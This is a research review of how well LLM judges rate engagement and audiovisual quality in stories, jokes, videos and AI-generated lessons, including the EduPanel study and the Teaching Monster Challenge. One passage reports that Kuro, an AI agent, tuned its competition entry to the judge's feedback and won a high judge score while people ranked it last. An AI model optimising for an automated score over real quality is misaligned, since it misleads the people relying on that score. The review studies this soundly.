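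The judges' scores had Kendall correlations of 0.32 and 0.37 with the crowd workers' averages. Two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.41 with each other, so Shimomoto and colleagues conclude that the judges may be a feasible alternative to human evaluation. The comparison somewhat favours the judges, because they were compared with an average, while each expert was compared with only one other person. A judge could also get a positive correlation just by recognising which commentary was AI-generated. Because the correlations combine all three qualities, they could hide a poor result on engagement.

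In *InteracVid*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used eight versions of their system to generate videos of livestreamers responding to viewers' comments. Gemini 3.1 Pro and ten people scored the videos for relevance, appropriateness and expressiveness, and the paper reports each quality separately. Expressiveness is the closest of the three to engagement because it covers gestures, facial expressions and demonstrations, as opposed to a flat reading of the text.

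| Quality | Lowest and highest human average | Lowest and highest judge average | Correlation across the eight versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.04 to 4.41 | 1.82 to 5.00 | 0.949 |
| Appropriateness | 1.63 to 3.98 | 1.32 to 4.67 | 0.979 |
| Expressiveness | 1.48 to 3.96 | 1.57 to 3.50 | 0.947 |

The judge's scores covered a wider range than people's for relevance and appropriateness but a narrower one for expressiveness. The correlation for expressiveness is still high, partly because two versions were so poor that any judge should have ranked them last. Without those two, the correlation falls to 0.74.

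Score compression can hide an improvement. When Zhang and colleagues trained the component that plans the response in one version of the system, the average human score for expressiveness rose from 3.26 to 3.63, while the judge's average rose only from 2.79 to 2.82. The study was small, so some of the increase in human scores may be due to chance. But a developer who relied on the judge would have concluded that the training barely improved expressiveness.

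### Stories

Researchers tested LLM judges on the engagement of written stories before they tested them on video. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) had language models score 1,056 short stories on six criteria, including engagement and surprise. When ranking the systems that wrote the stories, the best judge, Beluga-13B, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.70 with human raters. A single human rater had 0.73, which is slightly too high because the average used as the reference included that rater's own scores. On individual stories, Beluga-13B's correlation was only 0.25.

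Averaging removes much of the noise at system level, but *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), which introduced these stories, suggests another reason for the difference. A system that is better on one criterion tends to be better on all of them, so a judge could rank systems correctly on engagement by judging only their coherence. Even for single stories, human ratings of coherence and engagement correlated at 0.62, the highest of any pair of criteria. This shortcut should work less well now that most systems write coherently.

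Readers' ratings were more reliable for engagement (0.46) than for coherence (0.29) or surprise (0.28), though the figure for coherence is very uncertain. Across three runs, Beluga-13B's scores had a reliability of 0.91 for engagement and 0.80 for surprise, so the model was much more consistent with itself than readers were with each other.

The models in that study are now old, but agreement about surprise is also low in newer work. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), judge and human scores for stories written by people correlated at only 0.01 for surprise. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration. Readers can see how elaborate a story is from the text, but how surprising they find it depends on what they expected to happen.

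*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) is more favourable to LLM judges. Gemini 3 Flash had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings, while an average person had 0.40 with the median of the other two. A median of three ratings is steadier than a median of two, so the judge and the average person were probably about level. But the criteria came from narrative theory and included whether a story was logical and complete. A judge can do well on those without predicting whether anyone enjoyed the story. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, recommend measuring individual attributes like these instead of seeking a single benchmark of narrative quality.

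### A preference that readers did not share

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a judge on stories of similar quality. Seven students compared 60 pairs of stories written from the same prompts. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which works through a task before it answers, and the other from a model without that step (GPT-5 with GPT-4o, or DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3). The judge combined open models, and its scores had correlated with human ratings at 0.646 on an earlier set of stories.

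The judge scored the reasoning model's story as more engaging in 95.8% of pairs, counting each tie as half a win. Readers agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070 across all their judgments, compared with about 0.72 on the earlier stories, which differed more in quality. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story overall in 80% of pairs and another in 37%, so no single score could have represented both readers' preferences.

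Low agreement between readers limits how well any judge can predict their choices, but it does not explain why this judge nearly always chose the same side. On engagement, DeepSeek-R1 won only 39.3% of readers' votes against DeepSeek-V3, yet the judge favoured R1 in at least 87.5% of the 20 DeepSeek pairs. That minimum assumes that every exception to the judge's usual preference fell among these pairs.

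Style may be part of the explanation. The judge's engagement scores correlated at −0.70 with average sentence length, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences, though this does not prove that short sentences caused the high scores. The 95.8% also counts how often one story scored higher by any margin, so a slight but steady preference would be enough to produce it and to give a developer choosing between models a clear winner.

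### Humour and tension

Humour seems clearly subjective, and how well a judge appears to rate it depends on the comparison used. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them. The judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *HumorRank* (2026) used 90 pairs and found no significant difference between a judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. With so few pairs, the judge could still have been somewhat worse.

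Differences in taste among human raters cannot explain some of the errors LLM judges make. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. People consistently found answers unrelated to the prompt unfunny, but the models gave them high scores, treating them as possibly clear, relevant and funny.

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), which varied the social identities of a joke's teller and listener, found the opposite pattern. Weighted kappa between people and judges was 0.60 to 0.85 for how acceptable and how socially sensitive the joke was, but only 0.13 to 0.19 for whether it was consistent with the character telling it. Agreement may have been higher on acceptability, even though it sounds more subjective than consistency, because the study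 used strong contrasts, such as a privileged speaker joking at a marginalised listener's expense, and people and models may have applied the same social norms to them. Agreement on whether a joke is acceptable also doesn't show agreement on whether it is funny.

*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures tension through forecasts of what happens in a story, using yes-or-no labels from a judge. The judge agreed with individual people much less than people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.257 versus 0.395). Both figures use individual raters, so they can be compared directly.

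### Predicting what viewers do

All these studies compare judges with people's opinions. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models*, instead predicted behaviour on Snapchat, measured as the share of viewers who watched a video for more than five seconds. They trained two models on 106,192 videos and tested them on another 8,459. Both models received eight frames from each video along with its title and description, and one of them, VideoLLaMA2, also received the sound.

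The table shows Spearman correlations between predicted and actual shares.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model designed to assess picture quality, retrained on the viewing data | 0.587 |
| Earlier engagement model | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (no sound) | 0.665 |
| VideoLLaMA2 (with sound) | 0.691 |
| Four trained models combined | 0.707 |

Sun and colleagues attribute VideoLLaMA2's advantage to sound, but the two models also produced their scores differently. VideoLLaMA2 calculated its score with a small added network, while Qwen2.5-VL generated its score as text. When Qwen2.5-VL also used an added network, its correlation rose to 0.674, which removed about a third of the gap. Sound may explain the rest, but so could other differences between the models.

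These correlations are much higher than most of those for prompted judges, but the tasks are not comparable. The models had learned from over 100,000 viewing results. Their target was also far less noisy than a few people's ratings, because the original dataset combined more than 2,000 viewers per video, according to Sun and colleagues. Even when individual viewers differ widely, the share who keep watching can be stable and fairly predictable. But that share covers only the first few seconds, so a video with a striking opening and a dull middle could score well.

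Some factors that predict how much of a video people watch are not in the video itself. *Beyond Views* (2017) studied 5.3 million online videos and predicted the average percentage watched from public information such as topic and channel, without any data on viewers' reactions. The predictions explained 77% of the variation. A judge that receives only the video has no access to the channel's reputation or regular audience.

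### Do human ratings predict viewing any better?

Bulathwela and colleagues compared viewers' star ratings with viewing records for 4,063 academic lectures. They measured engagement as the median share of a lecture that people watched. Viewers did not generally watch a larger share of higher-rated lectures. Viewers did tend to abandon poorly rated lectures, but the share they watched of highly rated ones varied widely, so a high rating was little help in predicting engagement.

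*Beyond Views* compares each video's watch percentage with that of videos of similar length, and finds that this relative measure correlates strongly with established notions of video quality.

The treatment of length may explain part of the difference. People usually watch a smaller share of a long video, so an excellent hour-long lecture can have a low median share watched even if it holds its audience better than other lectures of that length. Bulathwela and colleagues considered adjusting for length but decided against it because they think a lecture should teach its subject as efficiently as possible. Star ratings have a further weakness because few viewers make the effort to rate, and those who do may be unlike the people who left.

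None of these studies compares a prompted judge, a panel of raters and viewing records on the same videos. Such a comparison would show whether a judge that disagrees with the panel also predicts viewing poorly. Without it, there is no good basis for claiming that either one predicts viewing better.

### Is a human rating the right target?

This gap in the evidence leaves most research on engagement judges open to an objection. If ratings predict viewing poorly, a judge that disagrees with raters may not be wrong, and could even be better at predicting what an audience will do. For example, Shimomoto and colleagues told their judges that engaging commentary, among other things, makes viewers more likely to watch to the end, but they checked the judges' answers only against people's ratings.

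The objection is a good reason to collect viewing records, but it does not make an untested judge more credible. The known errors also don't suggest that judges understand audiences better than human raters do. A judge that rates irrelevant answers as funny is unlikely to be detecting something the raters missed.

Viewing records are also a flawed target because they mix interest in the content with the effects of its length, its title and the viewer's need for the information. For example, a misleading title might keep people watching past the five-second mark but leave them annoyed. The five-second measure would count that video as a success, even though viewers' ratings would reflect their annoyance.

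The better target therefore depends on the decision. Viewing records suit a platform that wants to know whether people will keep watching, and ratings suit a film-maker who wants to know whether they enjoyed the film. A teacher may need both, because students have to keep watching a lesson to learn from it but can watch all of it without understanding it.

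## Teaching videos: both qualities judged side by side

A video lesson needs pictures that fit its narration, and it must keep a student watching. Two linked studies from National Taiwan University tested LLM judges on these lessons in 2026. In one, the judge EduPanel agreed with a panel of experts about as closely as a typical panel member did. In the other, a judge adapted from EduPanel picked ten competition entries, but its ranking of them was almost unrelated to people's preferences.

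### EduPanel and twelve experts

Dong and colleagues compared an LLM judge with human experts on 12 teaching videos, three on each of four topics, including cell division and Kepler's third law. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored each video three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

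Several of the ten criteria cover parts of audiovisual alignment or engagement, though none rates either quality directly. Visual explanation power and visual design concern how well the picture supports the lesson. Pacing, questions to the viewer and prompts for students to work something out affect whether a student stays involved.

Dong and colleagues calculated a consensus score for each video and criterion by dropping the highest and lowest of the 12 expert scores and averaging the other ten. The judge's mean absolute error against this consensus was 0.85, while the median expert's was 0.87 and individual experts ranged from 0.58 to 1.00. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because each expert's own scores helped to form the consensus. If the consensus were a plain average of all 12 scores, comparing each expert with only the other 11 would multiply their error by 12/11, raising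 the median from 0.87 to about 0.95.

The judge was therefore at least as close to the group as a typical expert, but this is a low standard because the experts agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38). An error of 0.85 is also large on a scale where the best and worst scores are four points apart.

### A reference that drew on the judge's comments

Most of the study's other results use a different reference, a final score that one researcher set for each video and criterion after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the judge's own comments. Results from a second version of EduPanel, which used a GPT model instead of Gemini, show how much the choice of reference matters.

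| Model | Error against expert consensus | Error against researcher's scores | Bias on visual criteria | Bias on transcript criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.67 | +0.24 |
| GPT | 0.87 | 1.00 | +0.06 | +0.02 |

The two versions were equally close to the experts, but Gemini was much closer to the researcher, who had read its comments. The researcher's scores still differed from Gemini's in 47% of cases, so they were not simply copied. Gemini was also sometimes right when the experts were wrong. For example, it flagged a video on meiosis for placing DNA replication in prophase I, when replication happens earlier, in interphase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Gemini's comments may have improved the reference or biased it towards Gemini's scores. The study cannot separate these effects because nobody set final scores without seeing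 the comments, so 0.85 is the safer estimate of the judge's error.

The bias columns show how far each version scored above the researcher on average. Gemini overscored by 0.67 points on the three criteria that depend on the picture (factual accuracy, visual explanation power and visual design) and by 0.24 on the seven that depend mainly on the words. If the researcher's scores were biased towards Gemini's, these figures understate how much Gemini overscored.

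Dong and colleagues conclude that the extra generosity on visual criteria is specific to Gemini, because the GPT version had almost no average bias on them. But that is because the GPT version's errors mostly cancelled out. It scored factual accuracy 0.66 too high, not far below Gemini's 0.83, and the other two visual criteria about 0.24 too low on average. It also received about 48 still frames per video, while Gemini received the whole file, so the difference may come partly from the input. Both versions overrated factual accuracy, which is the easiest of the three to check against the content.

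### Removing the picture and the student

Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the judge to find out which mattered. The table compares each version's scores with the researcher's. The content criteria are factual accuracy and topic coverage, and the learner criteria are vocabulary, prerequisite knowledge and pacing.

| Version of the judge | Error, all criteria | Correlation | Error, content criteria | Error, learner criteria |
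|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full judge | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| One model call instead of three components | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Neutral student profile | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Transcript only | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 1.19 |

Without the video, the judge's scores hardly followed the reference. Its bias on visual criteria also changed from +0.67 to −0.45, which Dong and colleagues take as confirmation that watching the video makes the judge score too high. The reversal is weak evidence for that, because the judge defaulted to a neutral score when it had no picture. A judge that gives every video a 3 will be 0.45 too low on average whenever the reference averages 3.45, regardless of why its scores were too high with the video.

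The large error on the learner criteria is more surprising, since the rubric treats the transcript as enough to judge vocabulary and prerequisite knowledge. Seeing the diagrams may help a judge decide whether a lesson suits a beginner. But the transcript-only judge's scores also varied less overall, with a standard deviation of 0.66 compared with 1.44 for the full judge, so it probably scored near the middle even where the transcript provided enough evidence.

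Replacing the student profile with a neutral one more than doubled the error on the learner criteria but barely affected the content criteria. The judge was therefore using the profile mainly to score the learner criteria, as it should. Replacing the three components with a single model call did not change the overall error, but it narrowed the range of scores, and this version never gave a 5.

A separate test checked whether the judge adjusts its scores correctly for different students. The judge and a group of non-experts scored another 32 videos twice, once for a middle-school student and once for a first-year university student. The table shows the average change in score from the younger student to the older one.

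| Criterion | Change in judge's score | Change in people's score | Videos where the judge's score rose | Correlation between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | +1.43 | +0.57 | 25 of 32 | 0.41 |
| Prerequisite knowledge | +1.47 | +0.57 | 23 of 32 | 0.20 |
| Pacing | +0.36 | +0.20 | 15 of 32 | 0.19 |

On vocabulary and prerequisite knowledge, the judge's scores shifted in the same direction as people's but about two and a half times as far. The low correlations also show that it often failed to identify which videos the change of student should affect most. It may have relied more on a general idea of what a university student can follow than on the demands of each video.

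On pacing, the judge's score rose for fewer than half of the videos, and Dong and colleagues do not claim that it can adapt pacing scores to the student. The test may be part of the problem. A slow lesson may suit a 12-year-old and bore a university student, so the score should not always rise for the older student. Human raters' scores also changed very little, so there was little change for the judge to match.

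In the main study, by contrast, the full judge's error on pacing was only 0.17, although the reference used to calculate it drew on the judge's comments. So a judge may score pacing accurately for a video's intended student but be unable to predict how another student would find it. The same limitation would matter for engagement, which also depends on who is watching.

### Experts who could see the judge's scores

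After the blind ratings, the same 12 experts saw the judge's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. On the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and their alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Eight of the 12 improved.

The gain in accuracy is smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10, when the reference comes only from the experts' blind ratings. No group rated the videos a second time without the judge's help, so some of the gain may also come from practice. The rise in alpha does not depend on the reference, but it would also occur if the experts had all moved towards the same wrong score.

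Dong and colleagues tested whether experts notice bad advice by replacing some of the judge's scores with ones at least two points away. After discarding unclear cases, they had 26 planted errors. On a five-point scale, the experts' average agreement was 2.73 with the planted errors and 3.85 with correct scores. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

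The experts seldom acted on what they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct score. EduPanel's advice was fairly safe in this study partly because experts mostly kept their first opinion, which also limits how much good advice can help.

### The Teaching Monster Challenge

*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition between automated systems. Each system received a topic and a description of a student and had 30 minutes to produce a complete lesson. In the preliminary round, 77 teams submitted 1,612 videos. A judge adapted from EduPanel, again running on Gemini 3 Flash, scored them all, and the ten systems with the highest averages went on to a crowd vote.

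In the vote, 59 people recruited online made 246 comparisons. For each one, they saw the topic, the description of the student and two videos, and chose the video they thought would better help that student understand. The top three systems then made 48 new videos, and a panel of teachers, school principals and professors ranked them and decided the winner.

The judge scored content accuracy, pedagogical logic, learner adaptability and, as a single criterion, engagement and multimodal presentation. A robotic voice, low-quality AI images and narration that does not fit the picture all lower that last score, so it does not show on its own whether a video was dull or had mismatched narration.

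Across all entries, the average scores were 4.31 for accuracy and 4.19 for logic, but 3.86 for engagement and presentation and 3.77 for adaptability. The judge recorded a monotonous or robotic voice in 33% of videos and narration that didn't match the picture in 23%. Lin and colleagues report no human check of these counts, and EduPanel's generous scores on visual criteria suggest that the judge may have missed some faults.

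To test adaptation, 69 human raters guessed which of three students a video was for after watching it. The odds of a correct guess were about 2.4 times as high for videos from the ten selected systems as for existing videos chosen without regard to the student's knowledge. Viewers could therefore notice that the systems were adapting their lessons, even though adaptability had the lowest scores.

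### The judge's ranking of the ten

The table lists the ten systems in the order the crowd ranked them. A system's Elo rating rises when it wins a comparison, and rises more if its opponent has a high rating. The judge's average covers all four qualities.

| System | Crowd rank | Elo rating | Judge's rank | Squared difference in rank | Judge's average | Engagement and presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
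| tsunumon | 1 | 1670 | 4 | 9 | 4.58 | 4.46 |
| ScaffoldAI | 2 | 1570 | 3 | 1 | 4.62 | 4.64 |
| OmegaZeroRe | 3 | 1567 | 9 | 36 | 4.49 | 4.34 |
| babyshark | 4 | 1505 | 6 | 4 | 4.56 | 4.55 |
| Phd.ICU | 5 | 1494 | 10 | 25 | 4.47 | 4.39 |
| Softfoundry Facepro | 6 | 1479 | 7 | 1 | 4.55 | 4.59 |
| BlackShiba Labs | 7 | 1477 | 5 | 4 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Team 67 | 8 | 1475 | 1 | 49 | 4.66 | 4.64 |
| teacher fat orange cat | 9 | 1388 | 8 | 1 | 4.53 | 4.64 |
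| Kuro | 10 | 1380 | 2 | 64 | 4.63 | 4.59 |

The squared differences add up to 194. For rankings without ties, Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], which here is 1 − (6 × 194)/990, or about −0.18. The paper reports −0.17. Either figure means the judge's ranking was almost unrelated to the crowd's.

The crowd ranked the judge's top two systems eighth and last. By their Elo ratings, tsunumon should beat Team 67 in about 75% of comparisons and Kuro in about 84%. The expert panel also ranked tsunumon first, followed by OmegaZeroRe and ScaffoldAI, though the experts agreed only moderately with one another (Kendall's W of 0.41, where 1 is complete agreement).

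However, the correlation of −0.18 is based on only ten systems. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 0.5, so the judge's true agreement with the crowd could be moderate. Other studies with few systems have the same problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges ranked nine chatbots, and their Kendall correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Even the lowest correlation was consistent with random errors, so the ranking alone could not show whether that judge had a systematic bias.

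The crowd's ranking is uncertain too. The width of the Elo intervals suggests that only a little over half of the variance in the ratings reflects real differences between systems, which would put the noise ceiling at about 0.74. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the intervals are too narrow. They treat every vote as independent, even though each rater normally compared the same two systems on four topics. Tsunumon's 90% interval lies only six points above Team 67's, so wider intervals might well overlap, though Tsunumon's lead over Kuro is safer.

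### Scores near the ceiling

Lin and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the judge giving the ten systems nearly identical scores. The scoring method makes this likely, because systems that avoid serious faults can differ only by fractions of a point. Each quality starts at 4 points, loses points for faults and gains up to 1 point for bonuses. Engagement and presentation has three possible bonuses: a lively voice, narration closely timed to the picture, and clear cues about where to look. A video with no faults and two of the bonuses gets 4.67, and one slide that looks poorly made reduces that to 4.37.

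The researchers then compared the criteria the judge recorded most often with people's stated reasons for their choices. In 99.7% of the ten systems' videos, the judge recorded whether the lesson relied too heavily on calculation, and its verdict was almost always favourable. A favourable verdict adds 0.2 points to accuracy and 0.25 to logic, but it does little to rank the videos when nearly all of them receive it. The crowd's most common reasons were visuals (34% of written explanations), coverage (30%) and examples (26%). On this account, people chose based on small visible differences, while the judge's ranking depended on differences that were "tiny, essentially random".

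Scores had already reached a similar ceiling during EduPanel's development. When Dong and colleagues tried 24 criteria on ten strong videos by human teachers, the average was 4.90 for logical structure, 4.80 for scaffolding (step-by-step support for the student) and 4.60 for the balance between concepts and procedures. They left all three out of the expert study because the scores could not separate good videos. The competition's rubric again included scaffolding and the balance between concepts and calculation, and counted each towards both accuracy and logic.

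The ceiling does not explain everything. The judge recorded visual cues in 97.5% of the ten systems' videos, but it could still have praised the cues in some videos and marked them down in others. The researchers would need to compare the points each criterion added or removed to show which criteria separated the systems.

The differences were also not mostly run-to-run noise. When the judge scored the same video three times, the typical standard deviation was 0.14. Each system made about 32 videos, so this noise would shift its average by only about 0.14/√32, or 0.025. The standard deviation between the ten systems' averages was 0.06, more than twice as large. A second run would probably have produced a similar ranking, although a new set of topics might not have. Lin and colleagues cite the judge's stability as evidence that noise did not cause the mismatch, which is hard to reconcile with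 calling the judge's differences random.

The ceiling account fits engagement and presentation worst. The ten systems' scores ranged from 4.34 to 4.64, almost twice the range for accuracy, so the judge separated them somewhat. But the scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.49 with the crowd's ranking, compared with 0.09 for accuracy. Tsunumon, the winner, had the third-lowest engagement score. With so few systems, the negative correlation could be due to chance, and the crowd voted on which video would help a student understand, not on which was more engaging. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a wider range of scores alone would have made the judge agree with people.

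Tuning to the judge may also have contributed, since a score becomes a weaker sign of quality once developers use it as a target. Teams received the judge's feedback during a warm-up phase and could revise their systems to raise their scores. In the blog post *I'm an AI Agent. I Entered a Teaching Competition. I Ranked #3*, Kuro, an AI agent that entered the competition, describes adding a synthetic voice, visual aids and conversational openings, after which its engagement score rose from about 4.0 to 4.4. The judge later ranked Kuro second, while the crowd ranked it last. This is only one case, however, and the winner had the same feedback.

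### The judge had chosen the ten

The judge's scores determined which systems the crowd rated, and this selection alone would lower the correlation, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In university admissions, for example, researchers can compare test scores with later grades only for the students who got in. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores had a correlation of 0.57 with later success. Among the 20% with the best combination of test scores and school grades, the correlation was 0.37, mostly because the weaker applicants were missing.

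A standard formula estimates the size of the effect when selection depends on the score itself. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give a version that recovers the full correlation from the restricted one. Rearranged, it predicts the correlation within the selected group:

r = ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²)

Here ρ is the correlation across all candidates, and k is the standard deviation of the scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. The ten systems' averages had a standard deviation of 0.06. If the standard deviation for all 77 systems were 0.5, k would be 0.12, and a judge with a correlation of 0.70 across all 77 would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.12 among the ten. Ten systems are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.12 from the observed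 −0.18.

The low correlation is therefore compatible with a judge that separates strong entries from weak ones well, but the formula cannot show that this judge did. Applying the formula to −0.18 itself gives a correlation of about −0.83 for the whole field, which is absurd because off-topic and placeholder videos were among the lowest-scoring entries. The formula greatly magnifies sampling error when the group is small and its range is very narrow, and it assumes a straight-line relationship, which placeholder videos are unlikely to follow.

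Range restriction also affects LLM judges of other content. In a test of document retrieval systems, *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.89 between LLM and human rankings overall, but only 0.51 among the 20 systems that people rated highest. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that adding more varied systems raises the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart. A high correlation across systems of widely varying quality is therefore poor evidence that a judge can pick the best one, though a judge with a low correlation among the top systems may still be able to screen out the weakest.

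### Three systems the judge would have rejected

The organisers' own three systems provide a test that avoids this problem, because the judge did not select them. One was a pipeline that used several AI models to write slides and narration. Another was Google's NotebookLM, a commercial product that generates narrated videos. The third retrieved an existing video from a collection of 257. People compared each of them nine times with three of the competing systems.

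| Organisers' system | Judge's average | Wins against tsunumon (1st) | Wins against ScaffoldAI (2nd) | Wins against Phd.ICU (5th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 4.25 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| NotebookLM | 4.32 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Retrieved video | 3.03 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The judge would have eliminated all three, because their averages were below the 4.47 of the tenth system on the shortlist. The crowd placed all three between first and second. Six wins out of 9 could easily be luck, but together the three systems beat ScaffoldAI in 20 of 27 comparisons, which would happen only about 1% of the time if people had no preference and the votes were independent.

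The judge placed the retrieved videos 1.6 points below ScaffoldAI, so neither near-identical scores nor range restriction can explain the result for these videos. Most of their penalties were for missing or only partly covering the requested topic. They scored 2.12 for accuracy and 2.47 for logic, but 4.01 for engagement and presentation, slightly above the average for all entries. The judge was therefore applying a structural criterion, perhaps correctly. The crowd also saw the requested topic, but may have thought a clear lesson with a gap would help the student more than a complete one with poor delivery. Some raters may also have recognised and preferred a human teacher.

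These results also cast doubt on how well the judge screened the entries. It clearly removed placeholder and off-topic videos, but the crowd did not compare any of the 67 rejected entries with the ten shortlisted ones. If people preferred NotebookLM's videos to those of the second-placed system, some rejected entries may also have deserved to be shortlisted. The organisers could test this by including a few randomly chosen rejected systems in the next crowd vote.

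## Why judges agree with each other more than with people

Agreement between several LLM judges is weak evidence that their scores are right. Developers train most language models on overlapping text and with similar methods, so the models may share preferences that people do not have, or miss the same faults. Five judges that all prefer the same dull video may all be making the same mistake. The clearest measurements come from text, where judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but matched people's scores much less well. The few studies of video and sound that used several judges had more mixed results.

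### When agreement between judges means something

Judges can agree with each other more than with people just because people's scores are noisier, even if the judges share no bias. Suppose judges and people respond to exactly the same quality, and two judges' scores correlate at 0.64 while two people's correlate at 0.36. The attenuation formula then gives a correlation of √(0.64 × 0.36), or 0.48, between a judge and a person.

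Detecting a shared preference therefore takes three correlations: between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people. They are related by

judge–person = c × √(judge–judge × person–person)

Here c is the correlation between what the judges' scores have in common and what the people's scores have in common. If c is 1, both groups are measuring the same thing. A lower value means the judges' scores share something that the people's scores do not, or the reverse.

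*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares scores from three LLM judges and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written judgments, on essays, dialogue and answers in seven datasets with ordered scales. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels in all seven. For single turns of dialogue, the average weighted kappa was 0.57 between judges and 0.39 between judges and labels. Noisy human scores could explain that gap, because an individual rater's kappa with the average of the other raters was only 0.36. They cannot explain the gap for learners' essays, where the judges' kappa was 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the labels, but a human rater's kappa with the other raters was 0.50. A shared tendency to score low could explain part of this gap, because these judges scored below the raters on six of the seven datasets.

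The judges also made the same mistakes. On the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' answers repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

### The score-geometry study

Mukherjee and colleagues measured all three correlations on text in Indian languages. Their 42 judges were 15 base models and 27 adapted versions of three of those models. The first dataset contains medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The second has 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, and three people rated each answer. Only the second dataset can be used to compare human raters with each other, and only five of the 42 judges scored it (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B).

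The judges and raters scored answers on task quality (whether the answer meets checkable requirements), linguistic acceptability (whether the language is good), and hallucination (whether the answer contains invented content). The first three columns of figures are Pearson correlations from the study, and the last is c, calculated from them.

| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | c |
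|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

All the correlations are between individual raters, so averaging does not favour either group. On the last two criteria, judges agreed with each other as well as people did, but the correlation between a judge and a person was only 58% and 66% of that between two people. Noise cannot explain the gap, because the judges' scores were no noisier than people's. A c of 0.58 means that the judges' common standard accounts for only about a third (0.58²) of the variation people's scores share, compared with about 70% for task quality.

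Examples from the medical dataset suggest that the judges shared a preference for medically complete answers, while people gave more weight to whether patients could afford care and whether the answer reassured them.

Mukherjee and colleagues call task quality objective and the other two criteria subjective, but many researchers would treat hallucination as a question of fact, such as whether an answer invents a clinic. The study therefore does not show that judges fail specifically on matters of taste. It also has only one objective criterion, and the difference between judge–judge and judge–person correlations ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The study tested only text, so the claim that judges of video share preferences in the same way is an inference.

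Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, but the study did not test that either. In the medical dataset, the two judges with the most similar scores were Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee different scores.

### Angles and spread

The "geometry" in the study's title comes from treating a judge's scores as an arrow. Subtracting the judge's average from each score gives the arrow's coordinates. The cosine of the angle between this arrow and the arrow for human scores equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. At 0° the scores rise and fall together, and at 90° they are unrelated. Doubling each score's distance from the judge's average doubles the arrow's length but does not turn it, so a judge can spread its scores more widely without agreeing with people any more closely.

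The angles in the table use a matched reference, which is the average of two raters' scores. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by the standard deviation of a single rater's scores.

| Criterion | Judge's angle | Held-out person's angle | Difference | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 56.4° | 4.3° | 0.69 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 64.4° | 11.0° | 0.73 |
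| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 63.8° | 9.3° | 0.78 |

An angle of 60.7° corresponds to a correlation of 0.49, and 75.4° to a correlation of 0.25. The judges compressed their scores most on task quality, where they agreed most with people, so compression and disagreement are separate problems. When Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted the judges' scores to match the distribution of people's scores, the angles changed by at most 0.13°.

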